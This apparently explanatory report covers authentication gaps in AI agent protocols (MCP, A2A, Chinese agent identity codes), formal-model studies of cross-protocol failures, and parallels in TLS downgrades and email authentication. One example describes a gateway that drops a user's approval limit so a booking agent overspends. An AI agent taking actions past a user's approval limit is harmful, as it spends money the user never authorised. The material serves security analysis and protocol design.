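Zhou and colleagues blame the speed of change. MCP went from no mandatory authentication to a fairly complete framework in about a year, and many developers seem to have built just enough for clients to connect. Dynamic registration is built into common OAuth software, so it was the easiest way to make a server work with every client. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by comparing servers built under different versions of the specification.

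Requirement levels may have contributed. MCP required clients to use PKCE but, according to Zhou and colleagues, only recommended that servers enforce it. A server that accepted logins without PKCE would therefore still work with every compliant client, and its developer would see no error. Zhou and colleagues want MCP to make server enforcement a MUST.

Requiring a safety feature may not be enough to get it implemented, though. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP required servers to remove dangerous content from their tools' output before a model reads it, but that the official software kit did not do this. MCP is not unusual, since companies often implemented OAuth badly even before MCP's developers adopted it. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 100 OAuth providers, mostly unconnected with agents, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

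A2A deployments also lag behind the specification. The software company MuleSoft moved its A2A connector from version 0.3 to 1.0 in August 2026, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). A2A treats a request that doesn't state its version as 0.3, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so a client that omits this one line falls back to the older version even if nobody intended it.

The Chinese documents call for authentication, while 40.55% of MCP servers have none. This doesn't show that the Chinese documents are safer than MCP, because it compares a text with practice, and MCP's text also looks much better than its servers. A fair comparison would test whether agents that hold Chinese identity codes authenticate each other before interacting, and whether services refuse a code after its issuer has revoked it.

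### What formal models of the protocols found

Zhou and colleagues tested whether developers follow the protocol specifications, while Zheng and Zhang tested whether a system that follows a specification could still end up in an unsafe state.

The researchers collected each protocol's official documents and extracted every clause that affects behaviour, noting whom it binds and whether it is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. They found 37 such clauses in eight MCP documents. They turned each clause into a structured record of who acts, what triggers the action and what changes as a result. The records distinguish between steps the protocol allows, accidents such as an expired credential, and hostile acts.

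The researchers then translated the records into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system can change over time. A program, the model checker, tries every possible sequence of events in a small version of the system. It prints any sequence that breaks a safety principle, and the researchers can replay that sequence against real software.

Zheng and Zhang checked eleven principles. Eight concern security, such as verifiable identity, explicit consent and refusing by default when something goes wrong. The other three ask whether the protocol defines its messages and sessions completely and whether its protections hold when someone combines it with another protocol. Stating a principle mathematically makes it precise. If *C(A)* is the set of permissions that agent A originally holds, and *D(A, B)* is the set it passes to agent B, the rule on delegation is:

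*D(A, B) ⊆ C(A)*

An agent can't hand over a permission it never had. If the traveller's agent may spend up to $500, neither the booking agent nor a third agent further down the chain can receive permission to spend $600.

The five protocols were MCP, A2A, ANP and two that share the abbreviation ACP, one of which connects code editors to coding agents. Each was checked against eleven principles, and 33 of the 55 combinations produced a violation. In a separate review of how complete the protocols are, Zheng and Zhang found that only connection encryption was fully specified in every protocol they compared.

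In some of the 33 violations, software breaks a requirement of its own specification, as with MCP's rule on tool output. In others, the specification only recommends a protection or doesn't mention it. A2A, for example, fails the delegation principle because it has no rule on delegation. Zheng and Zhang label these cases separately, but they illustrate the labels with examples and don't give a full breakdown, so readers can't tell how many of the 33 violations are broken requirements.

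Some of the principles are also very demanding. For example, the auditing principle requires at least as many log records as messages. A2A recommends audit trails only for sensitive operations, so a developer who followed all of A2A's advice could still fail to meet the principle. Zheng and Zhang also say A2A specifies neither audit obligations nor credential revocation, but version 1.0 recommends both. They may have read an older version or counted only requirements.

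### How a consent rule disappears between two protocols

Zheng and Zhang's results for combined protocols are the most relevant to a split between ecosystems. They built five models in which two systems connect through a bridge (a kind of gateway) or a chain of servers. Of the 21 safety properties they defined for these models, 20 failed. Analyzing one protocol alone would have revealed none of these failures.

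One of the patterns involves consent, and the traveller's ticket shows that it can occur without anyone behaving badly. Suppose ecosystem A's protocol requires an agent to get the traveller's approval before spending more than $500, ecosystem B's protocol has no approval step, and a gateway connects the two.

1. The traveller's agent asks for a ticket, and the gateway translates the request into B's format. B has no field for "ask her first above $500", so the gateway leaves it out.
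2. The booking agent finds a ticket for $540. Its protocol requires it to check whether the caller may buy tickets. The gateway has a valid credential, so the answer is yes.
3. The booking agent buys the ticket, and the gateway tells the traveller's agent that the task is complete.

Both agents followed their own protocol. Ecosystem A's approval rule applied to purchases made under A's protocol, but this purchase took place under B's, where the booking agent had no approval step. The requirement was lost in the gateway, which neither specification covers. Zheng and Zhang found that neither protocol's audit trail covers what a bridge does.

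A2A would do better than the imaginary protocol B because the booking agent could use its authorization-required state to signal that it needs approval, and a gateway could translate that back into a request to the traveller. But A2A doesn't require the agent to pause before buying a $540 ticket, so the traveller would depend on whether a developer in another ecosystem chose to make it pause. A signed payment mandate that reached the payment parties intact would protect her better, even if the gateway had lost the approval rule.

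The result of 20 failures out of 21 mainly shows that the specifications lack rules for gateways, not that gateways usually fail. A model checker reports a failure if any permitted sequence of events leads to one, and because none of the specifications restricts gateways, the models permit a gateway to do almost anything. A well-built gateway could still carry every approval across. Similarly, the one property that held, the separation of domains in a model of federated agents, held because of how Zheng and Zhang built that model.

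The models are also small, with two or three agents and two permissions, which makes their passes less reliable than their failures. A sequence that breaks a rule with three agents can usually also occur among thousands, but a larger system might fail a check that a small one passed.

More seriously, the results are preliminary. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on real software, but they are withholding the details while they notify the affected developers and have yet to publish confirmation that the combined failures occur in practice. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It describes a full grid of eleven principles for every protocol, but elsewhere says one of the ACPs failed four of the seven principles checked.

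The paper dates from March 2026, and its bibliography cites MCP's first version, although the text discusses later rules. One of the eleven principles says that credentials must be revoked when a session closes, but MCP's July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so the principle can no longer be applied to MCP. A token can still outlive the task that needed it, depending on how soon it expires and whether its issuer revokes it.

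The July revision doesn't affect the ticket example, because the loss happens in the gateway. China's protocol was not among the five that Zheng and Zhang modelled, so a gateway between it and MCP or A2A is still untested. Such a gateway could preserve the traveller's approval only if the Chinese documents provide a place for it.

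## What did web encryption lose by keeping weak versions alive?

For more than a decade, web encryption lost part of the benefit of its improvements. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts https connections, grew out of an older protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). Browsers and servers adopted stronger versions as engineers published them, but kept the old ones so that nobody would lose access to a website. An attacker could therefore sometimes force two up-to-date computers to use weak encryption even though both supported something stronger. This mostly ended for web users when browser makers dropped support for the old versions.

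### How two computers agree on a cipher

A browser opens a secure connection by sending a list of the TLS versions and cipher suites (named combinations of encryption algorithms) it supports. The server picks a version and a suite that it also supports, then replies with its choice and a certificate that proves which site it is. The two sides calculate shared keys and start encrypting. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, requires servers to ignore any suite they don't recognize, so engineers can add new suites without breaking old servers. It also requires the server to end the connection if the two sides have nothing in common.

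A connection has to use a cipher suite that both the client and the server accept. Two well-configured computers normally choose one of the strongest suites they share, but an attacker who controls the network between them would prefer the weakest. Adding a strong suite to both sides improves the normal outcome but not the worst possible one, which improves only when at least one side stops accepting the weak suite.

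TLS has long had a defence against tampering with these lists. At the end of the opening exchange, called the handshake, each side sends a cryptographic checksum of the messages it has sent and received. If an attacker has changed a list in transit, the checksums won't match. But the keys for the checksum come from the same handshake, so if the key exchange is weak enough to break, the checksum does little to stop an attacker from forcing the two sides to use it.

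### Export-grade ciphers

Some of the weak suites came from US restrictions on exporting strong cryptography in the 1990s. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 complied by including "export-grade" suites, meant for products sold abroad, alongside stronger ones. Some of the export suites limited a number used in the key exchange to 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept accepting export suites so that old software could still connect.

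Modern browsers never asked for those suites, so this looked harmless until researchers announced FREAK on March 3, 2015. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his colleagues had discovered the weakness at INRIA, a French computer science institute. Bugs in several browsers, including Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome, let an attacker force them to use export-grade encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of https servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export suites.

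A week later, the websites of the US Senate and ICBC, a Chinese state-owned bank, were among the popular sites that still accepted them. American officials had intended the weakness for foreigners' encryption, but by 2015 it also exposed Americans.

Publicity had a large but uneven effect. Among servers with trusted certificates, the share that accepted export suites fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. A few large operators may have run many of the servers that changed quickly.

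In May 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, which involved a different group of export suites. The fault lay in the protocol itself, so a browser could follow the specification and still be vulnerable. Logjam affected every modern browser, 8.4% of the million most popular domains, 3.4% of sites with browser-trusted certificates and 14.8% of mail servers that offered encryption. After a week of preparatory calculation, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing short keys, and Google removed the affected method of key exchange from Chrome entirely.

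All these percentages measure exposure. They don't show how many people had their traffic read.

### Browsers that retried with older versions

Browsers weakened their own connections to get around faulty servers. When a browser offers a newer version of TLS than a server supports, the server is supposed to reply with the highest version it does support. Many servers rejected the connection instead. Browser makers couldn't fix other people's servers, so their browsers tried again, offering only an older version and going down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

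A connection could fail because of a faulty server, a poor network or deliberate interference. The browser couldn't distinguish between these causes, and any of them could lead it to retry with weaker encryption.

In October 2014, Google researchers disclosed POODLE, a flaw in SSL 3.0 that could expose passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in. Mozilla (2014) reported that Firefox used SSL 3.0 for only about 0.3% of its HTTPS connections, but almost all websites accepted it to support old browsers. Only Internet Explorer 6 still needed it. About 0.42% of the million most popular domains relied on it for at least some of their pages or services. Browsers and websites therefore put nearly everyone at risk to keep a very small number of connections working.

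TLS 1.0 had replaced SSL 3.0 fifteen years earlier. *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, blames competition between browsers for the delay in dropping SSL 3.0. A browser that refused it would lose some users when a site stopped working, and its better encryption would attract hardly anyone. The post argues that browser makers should have agreed on a shared date for dropping it five or ten years earlier.

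When the post appeared, Firefox was the only major browser with a definite plan to drop SSL 3.0, but the others soon followed. By the time Mozilla released Firefox 34 with SSL 3.0 disabled, less than two months after the disclosure, Google intended to do the same in Chrome 40, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Fixes Vulnerabilities, Disables SSL 3.0 in Firefox 34*. Fear of losing users helps explain the fifteen-year delay, but that risk hadn't changed, so the public disclosure of the flaw probably prompted browser makers to act.

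### Detecting a downgrade

Google started fixing the retries eight months before POODLE. From February 2014, Chrome and Google's own websites used a signal that marks a retry, according to Qualys' *SSL 3 is dead, killed by the POODLE attack* (2014). *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) made the signal a standard in April 2015. A browser that retries with an older version adds the signal to its greeting. If the server supports a newer version, the retry was unnecessary and the server can refuse the connection.

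The signal works only if both sides support it, and Moeller and Langley wrote in the standard that clients SHOULD send it. They allowed clients to leave it out while a new version was still causing problems, because connecting with a slightly older version could be better than not connecting at all. They also warned that the signal was no substitute for servers that negotiate versions correctly.

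TLS 1.3, released in 2018, includes a protection that doesn't depend on the browser announcing a retry. Every server sends a random number at the start of a connection. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it must replace the last eight bytes of that number with a fixed marker containing the text "DOWNGRD". A browser that also supports TLS 1.3 must close the connection if it finds the marker, because both sides could have used the newer version. The server normally signs the random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed. The exception is an old type of key exchange, no longer allowed in TLS 1.3, in which the server signs nothing.

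TLS 1.3 also requires a server that proves its identity with a certificate to sign the whole handshake, including the choice of cipher suite, which older versions left out of the signature. To work around the faulty servers, a TLS 1.3 browser puts "1.2" in the old version field and lists the versions it actually supports in a separate extension, which older servers ignore. Browsers then have much less need to retry with weaker versions.

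Ignoring unfamiliar fields is useful here because the connection falls back to a version both sides support, and the marker reveals any unnecessary fallback. The spending limit on the traveller's ticket has no such marker, so her agent wouldn't detect that a booking agent had ignored the limit.

### Refusing the old versions

A downgrade marker can't help when one side supports nothing better, and it can't repair the old version. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 rely on SHA-1, which cryptographers have broken, and don't let the two sides choose a stronger algorithm for handshake signatures. Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, add that each extra version gives administrators more chances to misconfigure a server.

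In October 2018, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop both versions. *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that only 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections still used them. The compatibility risk assessment in Chrome's formal proposal, *Intent to Deprecate*, lists Edge, Firefox and Safari as favouring removal. The four announcements were close to the joint action that the Princeton post had called for four years earlier.

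The companies gave more than a year's notice. Google planned to disable the old versions in Chrome in early 2020 but let businesses turn them back on until January 2021. Mozilla planned to require TLS 1.2 from March 10, 2020, but offer a temporary button to override the block. The pandemic then delayed the change by a few months because some government websites with health information still depended on the old versions.

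The IETF, which maintains TLS, changed its rule last. In March 2021, Moriarty and Farrell changed its advice on using TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from SHOULD NOT to MUST NOT. All mainstream browsers had dropped both versions by then, but many servers had not. Kopriva (2021) reported in *Old TLS versions* that support was still above 50% that month in data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems. This mattered little for someone using an up-to-date browser, because one side's refusal is enough to remove the weak version from *C ∩ S*.

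The table shows how long each weakness lasted. The usage figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts servers that would accept the weak option, and the other two count connections that used it.

| Weak option | When the need for it ended | Use before removal | When browsers shut it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade suites | 2000, when the US relaxed its rules | 36.7% of servers with trusted certificates (2015) | 2015 |
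| SSL 3.0 | 1999, when TLS 1.0 replaced it | 0.3% of Firefox connections (2014) | From late 2014 |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 2008, when TLS 1.2 replaced them | 0.5% of Chrome connections (2018) | 2020 |

### National cipher suites

China and Russia each have their own cipher suites for TLS. *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (Yang, 2021) describes how to use Chinese algorithms that were becoming mandatory in China. *GOST Cipher Suites for Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Smyshlyaev, Alekseev and colleagues, 2023) does the same for Russia's national algorithms. The IETF has not endorsed either set.

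Nobody designed the Chinese suites to be weak, which is their most important difference from the export ciphers. Yang knew of no security problems in the algorithms when he wrote, and the international standards body ISO had already accepted two of the three. He also forbade using the suites with any version older than TLS 1.3, so a developer who adds them doesn't have to keep supporting an old version. The Russian suites are also written for TLS 1.3.

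A browser that supports both Chinese and ordinary cipher suites can still reach a foreign server, which picks an ordinary one. A server that accepts only the Chinese suites shares none with most foreign browsers, so the connection fails. This is inconvenient but safe, because the two sides don't fall back to an unprotected connection.

The Chinese rules also cover how a site proves its identity. A site that uses them needs a certificate with a Chinese type of key, from an issuer that signs with the Chinese algorithm. A site that serves both kinds of browser would need two certificates, and possibly two issuers.

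Researchers abroad may study national algorithms less, so flaws could take longer to find. But using the same cryptography worldwide is also risky. Many servers used the same standard numbers in their key exchanges, and Adrian and colleagues estimated that an attacker who did the preparatory work for one 1,024-bit set of these numbers could eavesdrop on 18% of popular https sites. When ecosystems use different algorithms, a single discovery exposes fewer people. On the evidence so far, the main harm from national suites has been reduced compatibility.

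### State root certificates

A split over who issues certificates can do more damage. Each browser accepts certificates from a list of organizations called certificate authorities. Any authority on the list can normally vouch for any website. A government that controls one could therefore issue a certificate for a foreign email service, intercept users' connections to it, and read their messages, however strong the cipher.

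In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install a government root certificate, which makes a browser trust everything its owner signs. The government used it to intercept connections to social networks and other sites, so the people affected lost confidentiality even though nobody had weakened an encryption algorithm. In August, Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject the certificate even on computers where the user had installed it. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft blocked it.

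Russia's case is less clear. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, sanctions led foreign certificate authorities to stop serving some Russian organizations and revoke their existing certificates. In March 2022, Russia's digital ministry set up a national certificate authority to supply replacements. The main Western browsers don't trust it, but Yandex Browser, a Russian product, does. The national certificates let sites that had lost their foreign issuers keep their encryption, so for visits to those sites the loss was mostly one of compatibility.

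The danger is that someone who adds the Russian root to an ordinary browser also allows the ministry to vouch for every other site. Yandex reduced this risk by accepting the state's certificates only for sites on a published list. (Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, can also help people to detect misuse.)

Foreign operators will face a similar choice over China's agent identity codes. A company in ecosystem A could trust the Chinese registration service only for identifying agents registered in China. The traveller's agent could then recognize a Chinese booking agent without letting the service vouch for her bank's agent. The company that accepts the credential has to enforce this limit, so the Chinese documents can't guarantee it.

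### Two sets of post-quantum algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break the key exchanges that most of the web has relied on, so governments are preparing replacements. NIST published its first three final post-quantum standards in August 2024. China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards opened its own call for algorithms in February 2025, and China was still pursuing a separate set in December 2026. TLS can accommodate more than one set of algorithms. Rescorla's current TLS specification describes key exchange in more general terms than the 2018 version, which makes room for the type of algorithm NIST chose.

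Separate algorithms could still weaken connections between the two countries. Suppose an American client supports NIST's post-quantum key exchange and an older one, and a Chinese server supports a Chinese post-quantum exchange and the same older one. Although each side has strong protection at home, they share only the older exchange, so an attacker could record their traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists.

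TLS 1.3's downgrade marker wouldn't detect this, because the two sides have agreed on the best option they share. Software makers can avoid the problem by supporting both countries' algorithms, unless a government forbids it. If neither side will accept the other's algorithms, they have to choose between a weaker connection and none. The 1990s export rules show how long a weaker option can last once it is in everyone's software.

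### Who could refuse for agents?

Stronger versions of TLS protected ordinary connections as soon as both sides adopted them. But they gave much less protection against an attacker who could interfere with the handshake until browsers refused the weak alternatives. A handful of companies could enforce this change because almost everyone reached the web through their browsers. Site operators who didn't upgrade lost visitors, and once the main browsers refused weak connections, visitors couldn't easily get around the rule by switching browsers.

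This power covered only part of the internet. Durumeric and colleagues warned in 2015 that mobile apps and other devices also use TLS, and a browser update doesn't fix those. Agents also mostly connect through software kits. The companies behind the most popular agent products could play a role similar to that of browser makers, for example by refusing MCP servers that accept logins without PKCE. But Yandex Browser shows that American companies' refusals don't bind a product from another ecosystem, and a Chinese agent platform would have no obligation to follow them either.

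Browser makers also waited to refuse old versions until few connections used them. SSL 3.0 and the early versions of TLS each accounted for 0.5% of connections or less when the companies announced they would remove them. An MCP client that refused every server without authentication today would lose access to about 40% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, though some of those are test servers that few users would miss.

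## Why did email authentication spread so slowly, and what changed that?

Email authentication spread slowly because it was optional and did little good until senders and receivers both used it. Receivers that enforced it strictly also lost some legitimate mail. Adoption sped up in 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders. More than half of the most popular domains now publish an authentication policy, but fewer than 40% publish one that calls for blocking forged messages or treating them as suspicious.

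### Three checks on a forged invoice

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which carries email between servers, dates from 1982 and had no way to verify a sender, so anyone could write any address on a message. Each email also has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the "envelope" address to handle delivery, while the recipient sees the address in the From line. SMTP doesn't require the two to match.

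Suppose a criminal sends the traveller from the ticket example an invoice whose From line names her bank. Her mail provider has three ways to check the message.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which dates from 2003, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the servers that may send its mail. The owner publishes the list in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up internet names. The traveller's provider checks whether the invoice came from a server on the list. But SPF covers only the envelope address, so a pass doesn't show that the name in the From line is genuine, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Matrix to Metrics*.

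With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server adds a digital signature to each outgoing message, and the bank uses DNS to publish the key for checking its signatures. A valid signature proves which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The fake invoice has no signature from the bank, but her provider can't conclude much from that, because some genuine senders don't use DKIM. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) dates the first draft of DKIM to 2004 and the finished standard to 2011.

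Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), published in 2015, ties both checks to the From line:

*DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)*

The fake invoice fails because neither check connects it to the bank's domain. The bank also publishes a policy on what receivers should do with messages that fail. It can choose "none" to request no action, "quarantine" to ask receivers to treat the message as suspicious, usually by sending it to the spam folder, or "reject" to ask them to refuse it. The bank can also request reports, which help it find forgeries and its own misconfigured servers.

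Receivers don't have to follow the policy. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, also states that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name. A criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and authenticate mail from it.

### Sender ID and the split of 2004

Email authentication split between rival designs almost as soon as it began. In 2004, an IETF working group called MARID tried to write one standard for listing a domain's mail servers. Some members favoured SPF, while Microsoft backed Sender ID (Lyon, 2004).

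Both designs used DNS records, but SPF checked the envelope address, while Sender ID checked an address in the message itself, closer to what the recipient sees. The same record could therefore give different results depending on which design the receiver used. In August, the group agreed to give Sender ID records a new version label to show which address they covered, according to the IETF's *Minutes of the MARID Working Group Sessions* (2004).

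Licensing made agreement harder. Microsoft had filed patent applications that might cover several of the competing methods. eWeek's *Internet task force shuts down anti spam working group* reports that open-source developers rejected Microsoft's licence as burdensome and incompatible with their own licences. The Apache Software Foundation also refused it. These refusals mattered because many mail servers ran on open-source software.

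The IETF closed the working group on September 22, 2004, after it missed an August deadline. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, explained in its notice *WG Action* (2004) that members had disagreed from the start about what the record should contain and how receivers should check it, and that data from existing deployments hadn't shown that either design was clearly better. Hardie (2004), one of the IETF directors responsible for the working group, thought its members would learn more from trying out their proposals.

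SPF outlasted Sender ID, but their dispute left a serious gap, since email had no widely used check on the From line until DMARC arrived. Even so, the dispute probably doesn't explain most of the delay. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) collects surveys in which 37% of popular domains used SPF in 2014 and only about half did in 2020, long after Sender ID had stopped being a serious rival. DMARC never had a serious rival, yet it spread even more slowly at first.

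### Policies that ask for nothing

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, provides the best early baseline, covering the million most popular domains in April 2015. Of those with mail servers, 47% published an SPF record, 1.1% published a DMARC policy and 0.22% asked receivers to reject forgeries. Yet Gmail could authenticate 94% of the messages it received that month, because a few large senders account for most email and they had already adopted SPF and DKIM.

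More recent counts differ because they cover different domains. Länge and colleagues scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) reports a single scan of a similar group, and *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) covers the top million. EasyDMARC (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, examined 1.8 million. DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* (2026) includes a much broader count by another vendor, Red Sift. The last column of the table gives shares of all measured domains.

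| Source | Date | Domains measured | Publish DMARC | Ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | April 2015 | Top million, with mail servers | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% |
| DMARCguard, from Red Sift | December 2025 | 73.3 million | 14.9% | 2.5% (rejection only) |
| EasyDMARC | Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 23% |
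| Berezin | July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 22% |
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37% |

Part of the rise from 26% to 37% among the top 100,000 comes from different definitions. Länge and colleagues count a domain only if its policy also protects its subdomains, while Chenard appears to consider only the main policy.

Domain owners have a good reason to stop at "none". A large organization may send mail through outside companies that handle its newsletters, invoices or support tickets. If it has forgotten to authorize one of them, a "reject" policy blocks the mail that company sends for it. Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none", using the reports to fix such problems and then moving to "reject". But 21.8% of the valid policies they found had no reporting address, so those domain owners would not receive the reports they needed to move on.

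Domain owners gained little from taking the risk. Of the 35 email providers tested in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 15 checked SPF or DKIM but not the sender's DMARC policy. If a bank's DMARC policy asked providers to reject forged emails, it would have had no effect on forgeries sent to customers of those 15.

Weak enforcement also made SPF records worse. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send mail in their name, and Herr and Levine attribute such broad lists to receivers' long failure to enforce SPF strictly. Operators can easily leave a mistake in place if it never causes a message to bounce. After Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faulty or inadequate records, the operators corrected 3.3% of the entries within two weeks.

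### The bulk-sender rules

Large mailbox providers could make the consequences of not authenticating mail much more noticeable. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy.

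Microsoft set similar rules for Outlook.com from May 5, 2025. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail from high-volume senders that don't comply goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may later reject it. Google tightened its enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

The rules greatly reduced the unauthenticated mail that Gmail received. Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Many unauthenticated messages come from honest senders with badly configured servers, so the figure is not a count of forgeries prevented.

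Domain owners also responded by adopting DMARC faster. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million additional domains with DMARC between February and December 2024, more than twice the pace of the year before. Google was measuring the success of its own policy, and Red Sift sells DMARC services, but Berezin's independent data also show adoption jumping after the 2024 rules.

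Enforcement rose much less, because all three providers accept a policy of "none". The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data, published by 58,064 domains, contains only a version label and the policy "none". Another 32,682 domains publish the same record without the final semicolon. Together, these domains make up about a fifth of all domains that publish DMARC, and their records don't protect anyone or collect reports.

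Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules did not move domains from publishing a policy to enforcing one. He found that the enforcing share of DMARC publishers fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month. This is weak evidence of a lasting plateau, because the share also falls when new publishers start with a policy of "none", as Länge and colleagues advise. In their data, the share of domains with full rejection and reporting rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months. At that pace, full rejection with reporting would take well over a decade to reach half of the top 100,000 domains.

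### Government mandates and national differences

The US government set a stricter requirement for its own agencies in 2017, when a directive called BOD 18-01 gave civilian agencies a year to adopt all three protocols and move to a "reject" policy. DMARC adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), and later passed 99%. The directive shows that large organizations can adopt DMARC quickly when they have to, though this pace would be hard to match elsewhere because a government can't give the same orders to every company with a domain.

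Outside such mandates, protection remains patchy even in rich countries. A March 2026 survey of 129 French maritime organizations, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), found that 60% had no enforced DMARC policy. Britain's cybersecurity agency planned to retire Mail Check, a service that helped organizations with DMARC, by March 31, 2026, according to DMARC Report's *The DMARC adoption 2026 domains records only 9 percent protected* (2026).

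EasyDMARC found that the share of phishing emails that receivers accepted fell from 68.8% to 14.2% in the United States between 2023 and 2025, but changed little in the Netherlands and Qatar (BetaNews, *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection*). EasyDMARC attributes the drop to mandates, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of better spam filters or a change in the mix of attacks.

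The evidence on large Chinese providers is older and doesn't show a national divide. In 2015, QQ, a popular Chinese mail service, had the same policies as Gmail, with a lenient SPF record and a DMARC policy of "none". Of the 19 providers that Durumeric and colleagues compared, only Yahoo, AOL and Facebook asked receivers to reject forgeries. These policies protect a provider's own name and don't show how it treats incoming mail. Unlike some other providers, QQ also didn't record the results of its checks in message headers, so outsiders couldn't verify them from the headers. The recent surveys of popular domains add little because, as Berezin warns, the list they use leans towards American and European domains.

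### Mailing lists, forwarding and small senders

DMARC's worst side effect was on mailing lists, which receive a message and send copies to every subscriber. The copies come from the list's server, so SPF no longer matches the author's domain. Many lists also add a footer or change the subject line, which breaks the DKIM signature. If the author's domain has a "reject" policy, receivers may refuse the copies, and the list's software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them.

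Yahoo adopted "reject" in 2014 and caused a wave of complaints and malfunctions, according to Durumeric and colleagues. Mailing lists have since adopted workarounds, such as replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own. Engineers spent a decade developing ways to avoid this, including a protocol that records each server's checks as a message passes through, but Herr and Levine report that none is widely used.

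Forwarding has similar problems. The nonprofit iki.fi forwards mail for 30,000 members. In June 2025, a representative commented under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that Outlook was rejecting 1,500 to 2,000 forwarded messages a day, almost all from well-known, legitimate senders. The messages had passed DKIM and DMARC but failed SPF, as forwarded mail often does. DMARC requires only SPF or DKIM to pass, so Outlook appeared to demand more than the standard does.

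A second complaint fits this interpretation. In *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515* (kho_dxc, 2026), a contractor for a public service reported in March 2026 that around 25% of its emails were bouncing. They passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM, and the contractor's system couldn't support the change needed to fix it. Two user reports don't show how common the problem is, but in both cases a large provider tightened a rule and left the sender to deal with the consequences. Neither sender could do much except ask Microsoft for an exception or change its own systems.

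Microsoft's and Google's terms are hard to refuse because so many people use their services. Berezin found that the two companies receive mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept email. Over ten years, the share of domains that run their own mail servers fell from 44.6% to 22.4%. The bulk-sender rules probably didn't cause most of that decline, which began long before them. But strict rules are easier for a large company to follow than for a volunteer. One reader who runs mail servers for his family told Berezin that Google usually marks his messages as spam, and that he doesn't have time to process DMARC reports.

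### The revised standard

DMARC joined the IETF's standards track on May 20, 2026, more than two years after Google and Yahoo began requiring it. The earlier version was an informational document. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) says work on the revision began in earnest in 2019. The large companies acted before the standard changed, as browser makers did with old versions of TLS.

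The new version removes the option to apply a policy to only a percentage of messages and adds a policy for subdomains that don't exist. It also includes rules meant to limit the damage to indirect mail. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish a "reject" policy, and receivers MUST NOT reject a message because of that policy alone. Without other evidence, they have to treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine".

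Herr and Levine write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Microsoft recommends "reject" to bulk senders. A MUST NOT in the standard therefore conflicts with common practice, and the IETF has no way to penalize a mail provider that ignores it.

### What carries over to agents

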